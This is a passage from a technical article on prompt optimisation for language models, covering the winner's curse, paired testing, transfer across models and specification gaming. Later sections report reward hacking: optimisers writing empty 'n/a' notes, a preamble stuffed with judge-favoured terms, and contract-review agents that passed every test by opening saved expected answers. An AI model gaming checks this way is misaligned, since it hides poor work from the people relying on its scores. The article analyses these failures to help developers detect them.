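Statisticians call this overestimate of the winning candidate's score the winner's curse. Testing more candidates increases it slowly, since $\kappa_K$ is 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. Using four times as many records halves the overestimate.

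If the candidates really do differ, part of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, adapt a standard result to prompt search. If the candidates' true rates have a standard deviation of $s$ and the independent measurement errors have a standard deviation of $e$, the real share of the winner's lead over the average candidate is

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}$$

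If $s$ and $e$ are both 4 points, the highest-scoring of 20 candidates would appear to beat the average by 10.6 points, and half of that lead would be real.

Hu and Tang tested whether measured gains were real, using small Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions, four rewrites at a time. They also scored every rewrite on 600 held-out examples. When they chose the best rewrite using 16 examples, between 1% and 51% of its lead over the others was real, depending on the task and model. Most rewrites after the first made the instructions worse. In a separate experiment with hypotheses fixed in advance, the final prompt scored 13 to 20 points higher on the 16 examples used to select it than on held-out examples. With 256 selection examples, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Validation scores also overstated the gains of established optimisers, by up to 26 points for GEPA and 7 for MIPROv2 with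 16 validation examples.

The bias is usually smaller with more validation data. Mitra and Mahmud report 17 edited prompts that gained an average of 7.9 points on validation examples and 5.2 on test examples, so about two-thirds of the gain was real. However, of the 12 prompts that improved on validation, three did worse on the test.

A longer search can increase the bias. When Chen tripled the rollouts for a search on mathematics problems, validation accuracy rose and test accuracy fell. An unrepresentative validation sample can also increase the bias. On AIME problems, Chen validated prompts for Qwen3-8B on the first 15 of 45 examples, and the best prompt scored 73.3% on those examples but only 46.0% on the test. With 15 examples drawn at random, the scores were 66.7% in validation and 55.3% on the test.

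### Fresh data, paired results and repeated runs

The simplest remedy is to run the starting prompt and the final prompt on records not used in the search. Hu and Tang found that 64 such examples removed the bias on average, although a single estimate of the gain was still off by about 6 points. If the company revises the prompt after a disappointing test score and retests it on the same records, it is using the test set to choose between prompts, and the winner's curse will again inflate the measured gain.

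Stricter rules for accepting a new prompt during the search seem to help less. Hu and Tang tried several, including one that picks a candidate using half the examples and confirms it on the other half. None reliably produced better final prompts than accepting every apparent improvement.

To compare two prompts, the company should run both on the same records and look at the records where only one of them passes. Suppose the old prompt passes 160 of 200 test records and the new one passes 170. If the new prompt fixes 14 records and breaks 4, the evidence that it is better is fairly strong, because two equally good prompts would produce a split at least that uneven only about 3% of the time. If it fixes 35 and breaks 25, the gain is still five points, but equally good prompts would produce a split at least that uneven about 25% of the time. Krazius and colleagues used this calculation, the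 exact McNemar test, to compare the best and second-best prompting methods on datasets with 200 test questions each, and found no significant difference in any of the eight comparisons.

Pairing, or comparing prompts on the same inputs, removes the effect of differences in input difficulty, which can be far larger than the effect of the prompt. In *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) scored 100 combinations of prompts for a two-step system on the same 30 questions, using three tasks and two models. Question difficulty accounted for 19% to 91% of the variation in scores, while each step's prompt always accounted for less than 1%.

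Another check is to estimate how large a gain luck alone would produce. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* did this for GEPA searches with 100 validation examples.

This 2026 study estimates that when GEPA compares nine candidates on the HotpotQA question set, luck alone typically produces a gain of 2.6 points, and a gain of more than 4.6 points in one search in 20. On a set of mathematics problems, GEPA gained 6.0 points, above the corresponding one-in-20 limit of 4.9, and the prompt also gained 4.4 points on the test set. But even a very large validation gain can be false. An edit by SkillOpt, another optimiser in the study, raised the score on the selection examples from 0.620 to 0.776 but lowered the held-out score by 3.2 points.

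A fresh test set can show that one prompt is better than another, but comparing optimisers takes repeated runs, because the same optimiser produces a different prompt each time. *When Does GEPA Merge Help?* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports three runs of GEPA, with merging turned off, on most of its tasks. The standard deviation between runs on IFBench was 0.8 points with GPT-4.1-mini and 2.2 with Qwen3-8B. On two sets of multi-step questions, it was 4 to 5 points with both models. With a standard deviation of 4 points, it takes about 14 runs of each optimiser to separate two whose averages differ by 3 points.

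How much scores vary between runs depends on the optimiser and the task. *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* (2026) found that the scores of MIPROv2 and SIMBA usually varied by less than 2% across three seeds. *SPEAR* (2026), which compares optimisers over seven seeds, reports that its own method varied more on harder tasks. Liu and colleagues report a smaller spread for ESPO than for GEPA. A weak optimiser model made the AloLab runs vary widely.

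### When a search is worth running

In the main experiment of *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, Zhang and colleagues tested six optimisers, each with the same budget of about 100 candidates. They ran each optimiser three times on each of four tasks, with 20 training questions and 100 test questions per task. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the task model, 49% of the 72 runs scored below the unoptimised prompt.

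The exception was HelpSteer2, where the model rates answers against a rubric and returns JSON. Each of the six methods beat the unoptimised prompt on average, by 1.3 to 6.8 points. If none of the HelpSteer2 runs fell below the starting score, about 65% of the runs on the other three tasks must have.

The "coin flip" in the title refers to how often optimisation helped, but not to the size of the effects. The average gain on HelpSteer2 was 4.8 points, while the average loss on each of the other three tasks was less than 1 point. Developers risk little beyond the cost of the search if they test the optimised prompt on fresh data and go back to the original when it is no better.

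Zhang and colleagues attribute the pattern to whether a task requires something the model can do but doesn't do by default. Haiku can produce rubric-based ratings in JSON, but it writes ordinary prose unless the prompt specifies the format. The other three tasks accept free text, which the model already handles well, so a better prompt helps little. They expect this explanation to hold for other tasks with a required format.

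Format constraints are therefore among the best cases for prompt search, if the starting prompt leaves the format unclear. The AloLab results fit this explanation, since Gemma could write valid JSON but wrapped it in a code fence. The lack of improvement on IFEval when the starting prompt already scored 90.8% also fits.

The paper also proposes a test to run before a full search. A developer generates 10 to 20 candidate prompts and compares the best one with the unoptimised prompt on 20 held-out questions. If the best candidate leads by more than 2 points, a full search is worthwhile. The test takes about ten minutes and costs about $5, and it separated HelpSteer2 from the other three tasks.

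One success in four tasks is weak evidence for a 2-point threshold, and the test is also subject to the winner's curse. Suppose 15 candidates and the original prompt all have a true pass rate of 80%. With independent results on 20 questions, at least one candidate will beat the original by 5 points or more about 89% of the time. Graded scores are less noisy than pass-or-fail results, but a developer with a pass-or-fail checker should test the apparent winner again on fresh records before deciding.

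### Telling real differences from noise

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, measure more directly whether a search has anything to find. When a program scores several prompts on the same questions, the variance of the scores has two sources:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{observed variance}] = \sigma^2_{\text{prompts}} + \sigma^2_{\text{outputs}}$$

The term $\sigma^2_{\text{prompts}}$ is the variance of the prompts' true scores, which a search can exploit. The term $\sigma^2_{\text{outputs}}$ comes from the randomness of the model's outputs, and it shrinks as the program runs each prompt more times.

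Suppose the company tests ten prompts on the same records, and the measured all-pass rates have a standard deviation of 5 points. Repeated runs of a single prompt have a standard deviation of 4 points. The variance of the true rates is then about $25 - 16 = 9$, which gives a standard deviation of about 3 points. By Hu and Tang's formula, 9/25, or 36%, of the winner's lead is likely to be real. An estimate from ten prompts is rough, but it uses the data better than looking only at the highest score.

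Gao and colleagues found that the prompts' true scores varied widely on IFBench, while on AIME the randomness of the outputs was the larger source of variance. Optimisation results followed the same pattern. With Qwen3-4B as the task model, a prompt generator they trained by reinforcement learning raised the IFBench score from 35.0 to 39.5, but the AIME 2025 score only from 47.0 to 47.2. GEPA raised the IFBench score to 39.1 and left AIME unchanged.

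Adding training questions can make the problem worse. If prompts help with some questions and hurt with others, these effects cancel out in the average, and the prompts' scores become harder to tell apart. Gao and colleagues' method, p1, therefore trains on the few questions where the choice of prompt matters most. Training on two questions from AIME 2024 raised the AIME 2025 score to 54.0, but a different pair gave only 50.1, and one question used alone lowered the score to 45.0. With the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the best gain on AIME 2025 was 1.4 points.

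On IFBench, p1 scored 37.4 with 16 questions and 35.4 with one, both worse than training on all 64. A rule such as "follow the stated format exactly" tends to help with every question, so adding questions doesn't cancel its effect. A developer optimising for format constraints should therefore use all the available examples.

### A plain search as the standard of comparison

Even when a gain is real, the optimiser's more elaborate features may contribute little to it. Chen tested this with a deliberately simple search called DCPS (Demonstration-Conditioned Prompt Search). Like APE, it generates prompts from a few training examples and keeps the one with the best validation score, without analysing failures or editing earlier prompts.

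Across six tasks with GPT-4.1-mini, DCPS and GEPA both averaged 61.14. DCPS used 55% fewer rollouts (1,761 against 3,936 per task) and cost 32% less. DCPS had the highest score on IFBench with both models.

| Method | IFBench, Qwen3-8B | IFBench, GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Unoptimised | 38.61 | 48.13 |
| MIPROv2 | 38.61 | 51.19 |
| GEPA | 40.65 | 49.83 |
| GEPA with merging | 29.08 | 49.49 |
| DCPS | 43.88 | 51.53 |

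GEPA kept an advantage on tasks that need more reasoning. It led DCPS by 6 points on HotpotQA with GPT-4.1-mini, and Chen narrowed that to 1.3 points by giving DCPS six times as many rollouts. GEPA also led on one set of mathematics problems with both models and on AIME with Qwen3-8B. GEPA reads a record of the failure, which may help more when an error can arise at any of several steps, but Chen's comparison doesn't test that feature separately.

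The tie between DCPS and GEPA in average score depends partly on one extended search. On HoVer, a fact-checking task, a short DCPS run with GPT-4.1-mini scored 45.67, so Chen extended the search to 7,068 rollouts, slightly more than GEPA used, and reported the new score, 54.67. With the short run's score, DCPS would have averaged 59.6, still close to GEPA's average, with far fewer rollouts.

In these single runs, GEPA's gain of 2 points on IFBench with Qwen3-8B amounts to about six of the 294 test outputs, and Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that another run could easily erase it. The large drop with merging is harder to dismiss, because the original GEPA experiments found a similar one. But when Zhao and colleagues repeated some Qwen3-8B runs in which merging had lowered scores by 20 points or more, the new runs scored within a few points of GEPA without merging. Merging therefore seems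 to cause occasional large drops rather than lower scores in every run.

On IFBench, the winning DCPS prompt for GPT-4.1-mini scored 96.7% on validation but only 51.5% on the test. Chen attributes the gap to a small validation sample and the winner's curse, but these can't explain most of it. The reported budget fits 20 candidates tested on 30 examples each. If every candidate had a true score of 51.5%, the best validation score would average about 69%. A more likely cause is that IFBench tests constraint types that are absent from its training data, so a prompt that works well on familiar constraints may help much less with new ones.

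### Small changes to the wording

People usually change an optimised prompt later, adapting it for other teams or adding new instructions. Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, had a language model paraphrase prompts and measured the flip rate, which is the share of answers that change between the original prompt and a paraphrase, averaged over the paraphrases. On a task with medical records, prompts with similar accuracy had very different flip rates, so high accuracy did not guarantee stable answers.

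They then searched for prompts with the highest value of

$$J(p) = 0.5\,F(p) + 0.5\,S(p)$$

where $F$ is accuracy and $S$ is the negative of the flip rate. Compared with optimising for accuracy alone, this lowered the flip rate in eight of nine combinations of task and model. The largest reduction was from 31% to 4%, for Llama 4 Maverick on a yes-or-no task, but accuracy there fell from 63% to 53%. A prompt that makes a model answer "yes" every time has a flip rate of zero, so a low flip rate is worth little by itself. Each score came from only 50 examples, averaged over three runs.

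More directly, the courier company can ask a language model for several paraphrases of the winning prompt, then run the checker on the outputs from each. If the all-pass rate falls sharply for some of them, the company should treat the exact wording as part of the system and repeat the tests after every edit.

### Other tasks and other models

A prompt's gains may not carry over to a different task. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, analysed almost 20,000 prompt revisions made by three optimisers. On tasks that require following a sequence of steps, edits that encouraged the model to monitor its own reasoning were associated with accuracy gains about 6 points higher than those from other edits, and edits that added irrelevant material with gains about 6 points lower. These associations often changed direction on other kinds of task, but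 only two of the 60 associations they tested remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Optimisers also change several things at once, so the study can't establish which change caused a gain.

Optimised prompts can transfer well between similar tasks. Gao and colleagues' best AIME prompt also raised scores on three other mathematics competitions by 1.5 to 7.9 points, and it improved the larger Qwen3-30B model's performance.

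Moving a prompt to another model gives mixed results. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tried 49 such moves on chess puzzles. Accuracy rose in 31, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found mostly neutral or negative effects on a test of logical inference, with an average loss of 1.4%. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) moved prompts from DeepSeek-V3 to two other models, where the gains were usually smaller and a few prompts did worse than the starting prompt. In *APO-DD* (2026), some prompts that had helped Qwen3.5-9B made Gemma 4 12B perform worse than it did with the original prompt.

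*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), the closest evidence to format checking, shortened the examples in prompts and measured how well outputs still met the constraints. Shortened prompts from Gemma 2 9B averaged 96.7% compliance on five other models, while one from Qwen 2.5 32B worked on none of them. A plain statement of the required format is probably safer to reuse on another model than wording that happens to correct one model's tendency, but these studies did not test that directly.

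Whether a search is worth running also depends on the task model. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Haiku with Amazon's Nova Lite, only one of the six methods still improved on the starting prompt on HelpSteer2, but the number that helped on another task rose from one to four. They recommend repeating their test after every model update.

### What a clean record proves

The calculation that gave a limit of 14% for 20 successful robot plans also works for the courier company. If its final prompt has a clean record, with no violations on $n$ new deliveries, the highest true violation rate $p$ compatible with that result at 95% confidence is given by

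$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05$, which is about 3.0. The table compares this limit with the chance that a prompt with a true pass rate of 97% would also have no failures.

| Records without a violation | Upper limit on the violation rate | Chance of a clean record at a 97% pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 54% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 22% |
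| 100 | 3.0% | 5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.01% |

A prompt that fails on 3% of records therefore passes 20 out of 20 more than half the time. If the company processes 10,000 deliveries a day, that prompt would produce about 300 faulty summaries. A test with a few failures still gives an upper limit on the failure rate, but the limit rises to about $4.7/n$ for one failure and $6.3/n$ for two.

The limit of $3/n$ doesn't apply to the records the company used to choose the prompt. If 20 candidate prompts each had a violation rate of 13.9%, each would have a 5% chance of producing no violations in 20 records. If their results were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one prompt produced none. To allow for choosing among 20 candidates, the company would have to use a limit of about $6/n$ or test the chosen prompt on new records.

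The records also have to be independent draws from those the system will handle. Running the prompt 30 times on each of ten records produces 300 outputs but reveals almost nothing about kinds of delivery missing from the ten. And the limit covers only violations the checker detects. If the checker misses 45% of violations, a limit of 1.0% on the measured rate becomes a limit of $1.0/0.55$, or about 1.8%, on the true rate.

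The limit no longer holds if the inputs change, because the test did not cover the new kind of record. Suppose the company has 300 clean results and then starts delivering abroad, so that 10% of its records now include customs notes. The limit for records without customs notes is still 1%, but the prompt might fail on every record with them. The overall violation rate could therefore be as high as $0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 100\%$, or 10.9%. Testing the new kind of record separately would bring the limit back down.

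A new model version is a more serious change because it can affect the output for every record. The 300 clean results came from the old model under this prompt, and without further assumptions they set no limit on the new version's failure rate. Moving prompts between models has had mixed results, so there is little reason to assume that the old rate will carry over. With an automatic checker, the company can run the same 300 test records through the new version before switching and calculate a new limit. It should also specify the exact model version where the provider allows this, so that the model doesn't change unnoticed.

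## Passing the check without serving its purpose

A prompt with a true violation rate of zero can still produce useless outputs, because the rate measures only whether outputs satisfy the constraints. The courier company's rules cover the JSON format, the word count and the customer's name. A summary whose note is "n/a" satisfies all three, so a checker is correct to accept it. Adding an instruction to write such notes would be prompt hacking, a prompt change that raises the score in a way the constraint's author did not want.

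### Why a search finds what the score omits

Suppose the company's search compares three instructions for the note field, with these made-up results.

| Instruction for the note | All-pass rate | Notes that staff find useful |
|---|---|---|
| Include every delivery detail | 94% | 90% |
| Include only the most important detail | 98% | 60% |
| Write "n/a" | 100% | 0% |

The rules produce this ranking because every extra detail uses up words and gives the task model another chance to mention the customer, so useful notes break the rules more often than empty ones. If the optimiser model responds to each complaint about a long note or a leaked name by changing the prompt to require less detail, and the search keeps whichever prompt scores higher, the notes can shrink until they contain nothing.

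A longer search is more likely to find a prompt that passes the check without serving its purpose. If one candidate in 50 contains a shortcut that earns a perfect score, a search over 15 independent candidates has a 26% chance of including at least one of them, and a search over 100 has an 87% chance.

The company could require the note to mention any damage. A prompt that ends every note with "Box damaged" would satisfy that rule too, so the company would also need a rule against reporting damage that isn't in the record. Every other detail that matters would need a similar pair of rules.

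### A robot that never moves

Formal specifications have the same weakness. Yang and colleagues published 15 driving rules for LAD-VF, their system for improving robot plans. The table applies these rules to an invented plan in which the robot stops at every moment, whatever the traffic does. It assumes that the traffic can change freely.

| Rules | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 8 | Eventually stop for a pedestrian, a stop sign or a light that isn't green | Pass |
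| 2, 4, 5, 9, 11, 12, 14, 15 | Don't move forward or turn in certain traffic | Pass, because the robot never moves |
| 6 | Always take one of the four available actions | Pass |
| 7 | At some moment, if a light is green, eventually move | Pass, if both lights start off |
| 10 | Whenever the traffic light is green, eventually move | Fail |
| 13 | Whenever there is a stop sign and no car from either side, eventually move | Fail |

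The robot passes 13 of the 15 rules, which gives it a safety score of 0.867. The eight passes in the second row are vacuous, meaning the robot satisfies those rules only because it never does what they restrict.

Only rules 7, 10 and 13 demand progress, and rule 7 hardly does:

$$\mathbf{F}\,\big((\text{Green light} \lor \text{Green left-turn light}) \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\neg(\text{Action} = \text{Stop})\big)$$

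Because the formula begins with $\mathbf{F}$ rather than $\mathbf{G}$, the if-then statement has to hold at only one moment. In a sample file that Yang and colleagues printed, both lights are off at first, so the "if" part is false at that moment and the robot passes the rule whatever it does later. If a light could start green and stay green, the robot would fail this rule as well, and its score would be 0.80. None of the 15 rules mentions the task itself, such as turning left at the intersection.

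A dangerous robot that ignores the traffic and alternates between stopping and moving forward can earn the same score as one that stays parked. It breaks rule 2 by driving through red lights and rule 14 by driving at pedestrians, but it passes the other 13 rules because it never turns and always stops again. The score doesn't reflect the danger because it counts every rule equally.

The reckless robot even satisfies the rule about eventually stopping for pedestrians. That rule sets no deadline, so the stop may come after the collision. Rule 14 partly covers this gap by forbidding forward movement while a pedestrian is present, but no rule forbids a left turn then. A rule with a deadline would be safer:

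$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{Pedestrian} \rightarrow \mathbf{X}\,(\text{Action} = \text{Stop}))$$

Here $\mathbf{X}$ means "at the next moment".

The sample file also makes it hard for any moving robot to do better than one that never moves. The plan chooses the next action from the current traffic, which may change before the robot acts. If the robot chooses to move forward on a green light and the light then turns red, it breaks rule 2. If pedestrians can also appear at any moment, every plan of this kind that ever moves forward breaks rules 2 and 14, and every plan that ever turns breaks at least three rules. A robot that never moves breaks only two, so no plan can beat its score. To fix the timing, the developer can compare each action with the traffic one moment earlier, again using $\mathbf{X}$. Yang and colleagues did this in one of their rules for an indoor robot.

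### Vacuity checks and progress rules

A developer can detect vacuous passes by making each rule stricter and running the model checker again. Rule 2 forbids moving forward when the light isn't green. Without its condition, it forbids moving forward at all:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(\neg\text{Green light} \rightarrow \neg(\text{Action} = \text{Move forward})\big) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathbf{G}\,\neg(\text{Action} = \text{Move forward})$$

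If the plan also passes the stricter rule, the original result did not depend on the traffic light. For rule 7, the developer can delete the requirement to move. The remaining rule requires only that at some moment neither light is green. The plan still passes, so the original result depended only on the lights.

The stationary robot satisfies 13 rules, and it still satisfies 12 of them when their conditions are removed. Those 12 passes therefore give no evidence of how it responds to traffic. Rule 6, the remaining rule, has no condition to remove.

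A vacuous pass is sometimes correct. A robot with orders to go straight should never turn right, so it should pass rules 5, 11 and 15 vacuously. The developer can list the actions each task needs and investigate only plans that omit one.

Progress rules address the problem more directly. For a left turn, the simplest is $\mathbf{F}\,(\text{Action} = \text{Turn left})$, but a careful robot would fail it if the road never cleared. Rule 10 has the same flaw, since a pedestrian might stand in front of the robot forever while the light is green. A fairer rule includes an assumption about the traffic:

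$$(\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}\,\text{Clear}) \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,(\text{Action} = \text{Turn left})$$

"Clear" means that the left-turn light is green and there are no cars or pedestrians in the way. $\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}$ means "infinitely often". If the road keeps clearing, the robot must turn at some point, so the stationary robot fails.

Adding this rule to the list would barely change the scores, because the stationary robot would still pass 13 of 16 rules, or 81%. The developer could instead give a plan credit for the other rules only if it passes the progress rule. The courier company could do the same with its notes, giving no credit for a short note that omits the delivery's outcome.

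### PrefPO and the IFEval-Hard experiment

Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026), in *PrefPO*, measured how often two optimisers, TextGrad and their own PrefPO, produced prompts with restrictions that nobody had asked for. PrefPO learns from comparisons between pairs of outputs.

1. The pool starts with the original prompt and a rewrite by GPT-4.1.
2. PrefPO picks two prompts from the pool at random, and the task model, GPT-4o, produces an output under each.
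3. An LLM judge, GPT-5, reads both outputs and a list of the requirements in plain English, but not the prompts. It chooses the better output and explains what is wrong with the other.
4. GPT-5 uses the explanation to rewrite the prompt that lost, and the new version joins the pool.
5. After 15 rounds of steps 2 to 4, a program runs GPT-4o 20 times under each prompt and checks the outputs with code. It selects the first prompt that passes every time or, if none does, the one with the highest pass rate.

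An LLM judge therefore guides the search, and the checker only makes the final choice.

Singhal and colleagues built the test set, IFEval-Hard, from the 148 of IFEval's 541 prompts on which GPT-4o failed at least once in 20 runs. GPT-4o passed 39.9% of these on a single attempt. Each prompt is a separate request, such as one for a poem that must end with a certain phrase, and has its own search. TextGrad also had 15 rounds, with GPT-5 revising the prompts and the same kind of final selection.

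A different LLM judge, GPT-4.1, then checked for prompt hacking. It flagged a prompt, by a majority of three votes, if the wording restricted the answer's structure or format more than the requirements did. PrefPO-Minimal is a version that tells the optimiser model to change as little as possible.

| Method | Prompts that passed all 20 runs | Average pass rate | Flagged for hacking | Length compared with original |
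|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextGrad | 84.5% | 92.7% | 85.8% | 14.7 times |
| PrefPO | 82.4% | 91.5% | 37.2% | 4.7 times |
| PrefPO-Minimal | 75.7% | 88.7% | 31% | 2.2 times |

TextGrad's lead over PrefPO is three prompts out of 148, which could easily be due to chance. If the reported scores come from the same 20 runs used for the final selection, both scores are also too high because of the winner's curse.

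The prompts differ much more. One request was for a poem, ending with a set question, about two people in a coffee shop. TextGrad's final prompt was 4,002 characters long and banned apostrophes, quotation marks, accented letters and titles. PrefPO's prompt was 350 characters long and also passed every run.

Singhal and colleagues suggest that a judge can compare two outputs more reliably than it can score one, which may lead to more cautious edits. They also point out that PrefPO revises only the losing prompt in each round, so restrictions have fewer chances to accumulate than when TextGrad keeps revising a single prompt. Their experiment didn't separate these explanations. Prompt length may also explain part of the gap in hacking rates, because the judge had instructions to check every line for extra restrictions, and TextGrad's prompts had far more lines.

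### A hack or a safety margin?

In one of the flagged prompts, TextGrad changed "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65". This could be a sensible precaution, since language models often miscount. Suppose GPT-4o's answers average the stated number of sentences, with a standard deviation of five. If that number is 50, about half of the answers will be too short. At 58, about 95% will pass, and at 65, nearly all will.

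Some margin is therefore reasonable, but "exactly 65" also forbids valid answers with 55 or 80 sentences. "Aim for about 60" would provide most of the benefit without ruling anything out. Similarly, the judge's instructions allow a suggested target but count any stricter hard limit as a hack.

That rule also applies to reasonable precautions. In one worked example in the judge's instructions, the task is to write a template for an advertisement of fewer than 200 words. The example labels the optimised prompt's 150-word limit a hack, although the lower limit was meant to keep the advertisement under 200 words after someone filled in the blanks.

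A better test is whether the user loses anything. If the courier company's prompt says "at most 40 words" instead of 50, fewer summaries will exceed the 50-word limit. For a simple delivery, the shorter summary is probably just as good. But a summary of three delivery attempts and a dented box may need 48 words, and the stricter limit could lead the model to leave out the damage. The company can compare summaries written under both limits to see whether the shorter ones omit useful details.

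The 85.8% figure therefore estimates the share of TextGrad prompts that contained added restrictions, some of which may have been harmless. The judge also flagged 12.8% of the original, unoptimised prompts. One was a request for startup ideas for developing regions that required an answer in English, although the benchmark doesn't check the language. If the judge wrongly flags 12.8% of clean prompts and misses no hacks, the earlier formula for checker errors gives true rates of 84% for TextGrad and 28% for PrefPO. The gap between the optimisers remains large, but both figures depend on a judge whose verdicts nobody compared with human ones. All three of its votes agreed on 83% to 91% of the optimised prompts, depending on the method, but the judge could have repeated the same error in each vote.

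### Formal, human and LLM-judge signals

Human ratings and LLM judges can cover qualities that the rules leave out, but they have weaknesses of their own.

| | Formal checker | Human ratings | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Only the stated rules, but sometimes every possible path | Preferences that nobody has written down | Any requirement that a person can describe |
| Noise | Repeatable verdicts, though some proofs end undecided | People disagree | Verdicts can vary, and errors often lean in one direction |
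| Cost | Usually low per check, but someone must write the rules | High per verdict | One or more model calls per verdict |
| Likely shortcuts | Omitted requirements and vacuous passes | Polished outputs that hide mistakes | Words and styles that the judge favours |

Human ratings can be very noisy. When 16 researchers and engineers rated optimised prompts for readability and similar qualities, Singhal and colleagues measured inter-rater agreement of 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The expense of human ratings offers some protection, because a search limited to a few dozen comparisons has little opportunity to exploit the raters' habits.

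An LLM judge gives a search many more ways to pass a check without serving its purpose. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of automated prompt searches for contract review and code assessment. In one, a judge compared the task model's reasoning with a reference explanation. The optimiser rewrote the prompt so that every explanation began with a standard preamble full of terms the judge favoured. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the task model was no more precise at finding defects.

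A small test can also make a judge look more reliable than it is. Wahi tuned a judge of code quality on 15 directories of software until 80% of its ratings exactly matched those of senior engineers. On the full set of 54 directories, agreement was only 51.9%. But the engineers had rated only the first 15, and a model tuned to imitate them had rated the other 39. If the judge still matched the engineers on 12 of their 15 directories, it matched the model on 16 of the other 39, or 41%. The fall could come from overfitting to the first 15 directories, from errors in the model's ratings, or from both. Matching on 12 of 15 directories is also weak evidence, since it is compatible with a true rate from about 52% to 96%.

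Four rounds of rewording the judge's scoring instructions never raised agreement on the full set above its starting level of 46.3%. Agreement reached 51.9% after Wahi told the judge to give its reasons before its score, but this meant the judge agreed on only three more directories than at the start.

Faults in the code that processes the scores can also let a bad prompt pass. In an early version of the code-quality search, the optimiser replaced the judge's scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then wrote text without the expected ratings, and the program recorded each missing rating as 3 out of 5. Because 3 was close to the average human rating, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the search selected the broken prompt. The program should have rejected outputs without ratings.

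Contract-review agents with file access took an even simpler shortcut and passed all 47 test cases by opening saved results that contained the expected answers. Without file access, they passed 68.1%. Wahi noticed because the expected answer to one case was wrong, and no honest review would have produced it. Wahi now includes impossible cases on purpose, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. The courier company could add a test record that requires a 60-word legal notice in a 50-word summary, which could pass only if something was wrong with the checker.

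These are one developer's accounts, mostly of single runs, so they show what can happen rather than how often it does.

Singhal and colleagues compared signals more closely by keeping the optimiser the same and changing the information the judge had. On nine reasoning tasks, PrefPO averaged 87.5% when the judge had the correct answers and 83.9% when it didn't. The difference was much larger on a task that involved working out what a pronoun refers to. With 50 training examples and no answers, the judge picked the better prompt only 45% of the time, and each revision lowered accuracy by an average of 5.4 points. With the answers, it picked the better prompt 90% of the time, and each revision raised accuracy by an average of 10.7 points.

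On IFEval-Hard, the judge was right 82% of the time without reference answers, because the requirements were explicit. All these accuracy figures count ties as correct, so they are somewhat generous. The judge made every choice, so this result doesn't directly compare a judge with a formal checker. But it suggests that judges work best on requirements that are clear from the output, and code can often check those too. For such requirements, the developer could use the checker to choose the better prompt and the judge only to explain failures.

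Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) found in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* that someone who can tamper with the feedback can also steer a search toward unsafe prompts. Developers therefore need to protect the feedback as well as the prompt.

### Weights, selection and prompts

Reinforcement-learning researchers call the broader problem reward hacking. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three ways it can enter a language-model system.

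| | Training the weights | Selecting among outputs | Revising the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The model's parameters | Which output the system returns | Instructions, examples or stored notes |
| Where a shortcut persists | In the trained model | In the scorer and selection settings | In the saved prompt |
| Typical limit | Training data, computation and a penalty for changing behaviour | Number of outputs per request | Length of the search and size of the edits |
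| What a reviewer can read | Numbers that are hard to interpret | The outputs and the choice among them | The full text and every change to it |

Let $\hat{J}$ be the average score and $J$ the average true quality, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap $g = \hat{J} - J$ shows how much the score flatters the system. For selection, mathematics can limit how far this gap grows. If the system draws $n$ outputs and returns the one with the highest score, its behaviour differs from the original model's by at most

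$$d \le \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

where $d$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The gap can then grow by at most $M\sqrt{d/2}$, where $M$ is the width of the range of possible scoring errors.

If the score never underrates an output, $M$ is at most 1. The gap can then grow by at most 0.31 with two outputs and 0.96 with 16. The 0.96 limit is almost useless because the gap can never exceed 1.

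Limiting the size of prompt edits does not limit how much the outputs change. The instruction "Write 'n/a' as the note" is only a few words long but could change every summary, while a long paragraph about punctuation might change almost none.

Wahi illustrates the differences with a calculation on five possible outputs, whose true quality initially averages 0.31. In one version, the scorer overrates two poor outputs that are rare at first. Selection first raises the average quality to 0.68, but with more draws the rare outputs are selected more often and the quality falls toward 0.10. A simple formula that stands in for prompt revision can't shift the probabilities as far, and the quality ends at 0.60. In the other version, the scorer overrates a poor output that is already common, and the quality under the same formula drops to 0.04.

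Wahi chose these numbers and formulas by hand, so they don't show which method is safest in practice, but they do show why a method that stays close to the system's normal behaviour can still fail badly. Writing a short note or stopping the robot is already normal for the system, so a small change can be enough to make it always write short notes or always keep the robot stopped.

The three methods can also reinforce each other. A prompt can make a shortcut more common, and selection can then favour it. If the developer later trains a model on the selected outputs, the shortcut may survive even after someone corrects the prompt.

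### What reading the prompt reveals

Wahi argues that prompts have an advantage over weights because people can inspect every change, but adds that they can't tell from a change in wording how it affects behaviour. The evidence supports both points.

Unlike a model's weights, a prompt can be searched for suspicious instructions, and some hacks are obvious in the text. Anyone comparing the old and new prompts would notice "exactly 65" or an instruction to write "n/a". In Wahi's contract and code searches, automatic scans of proposed edits rejected three that told the model to read files or run commands.

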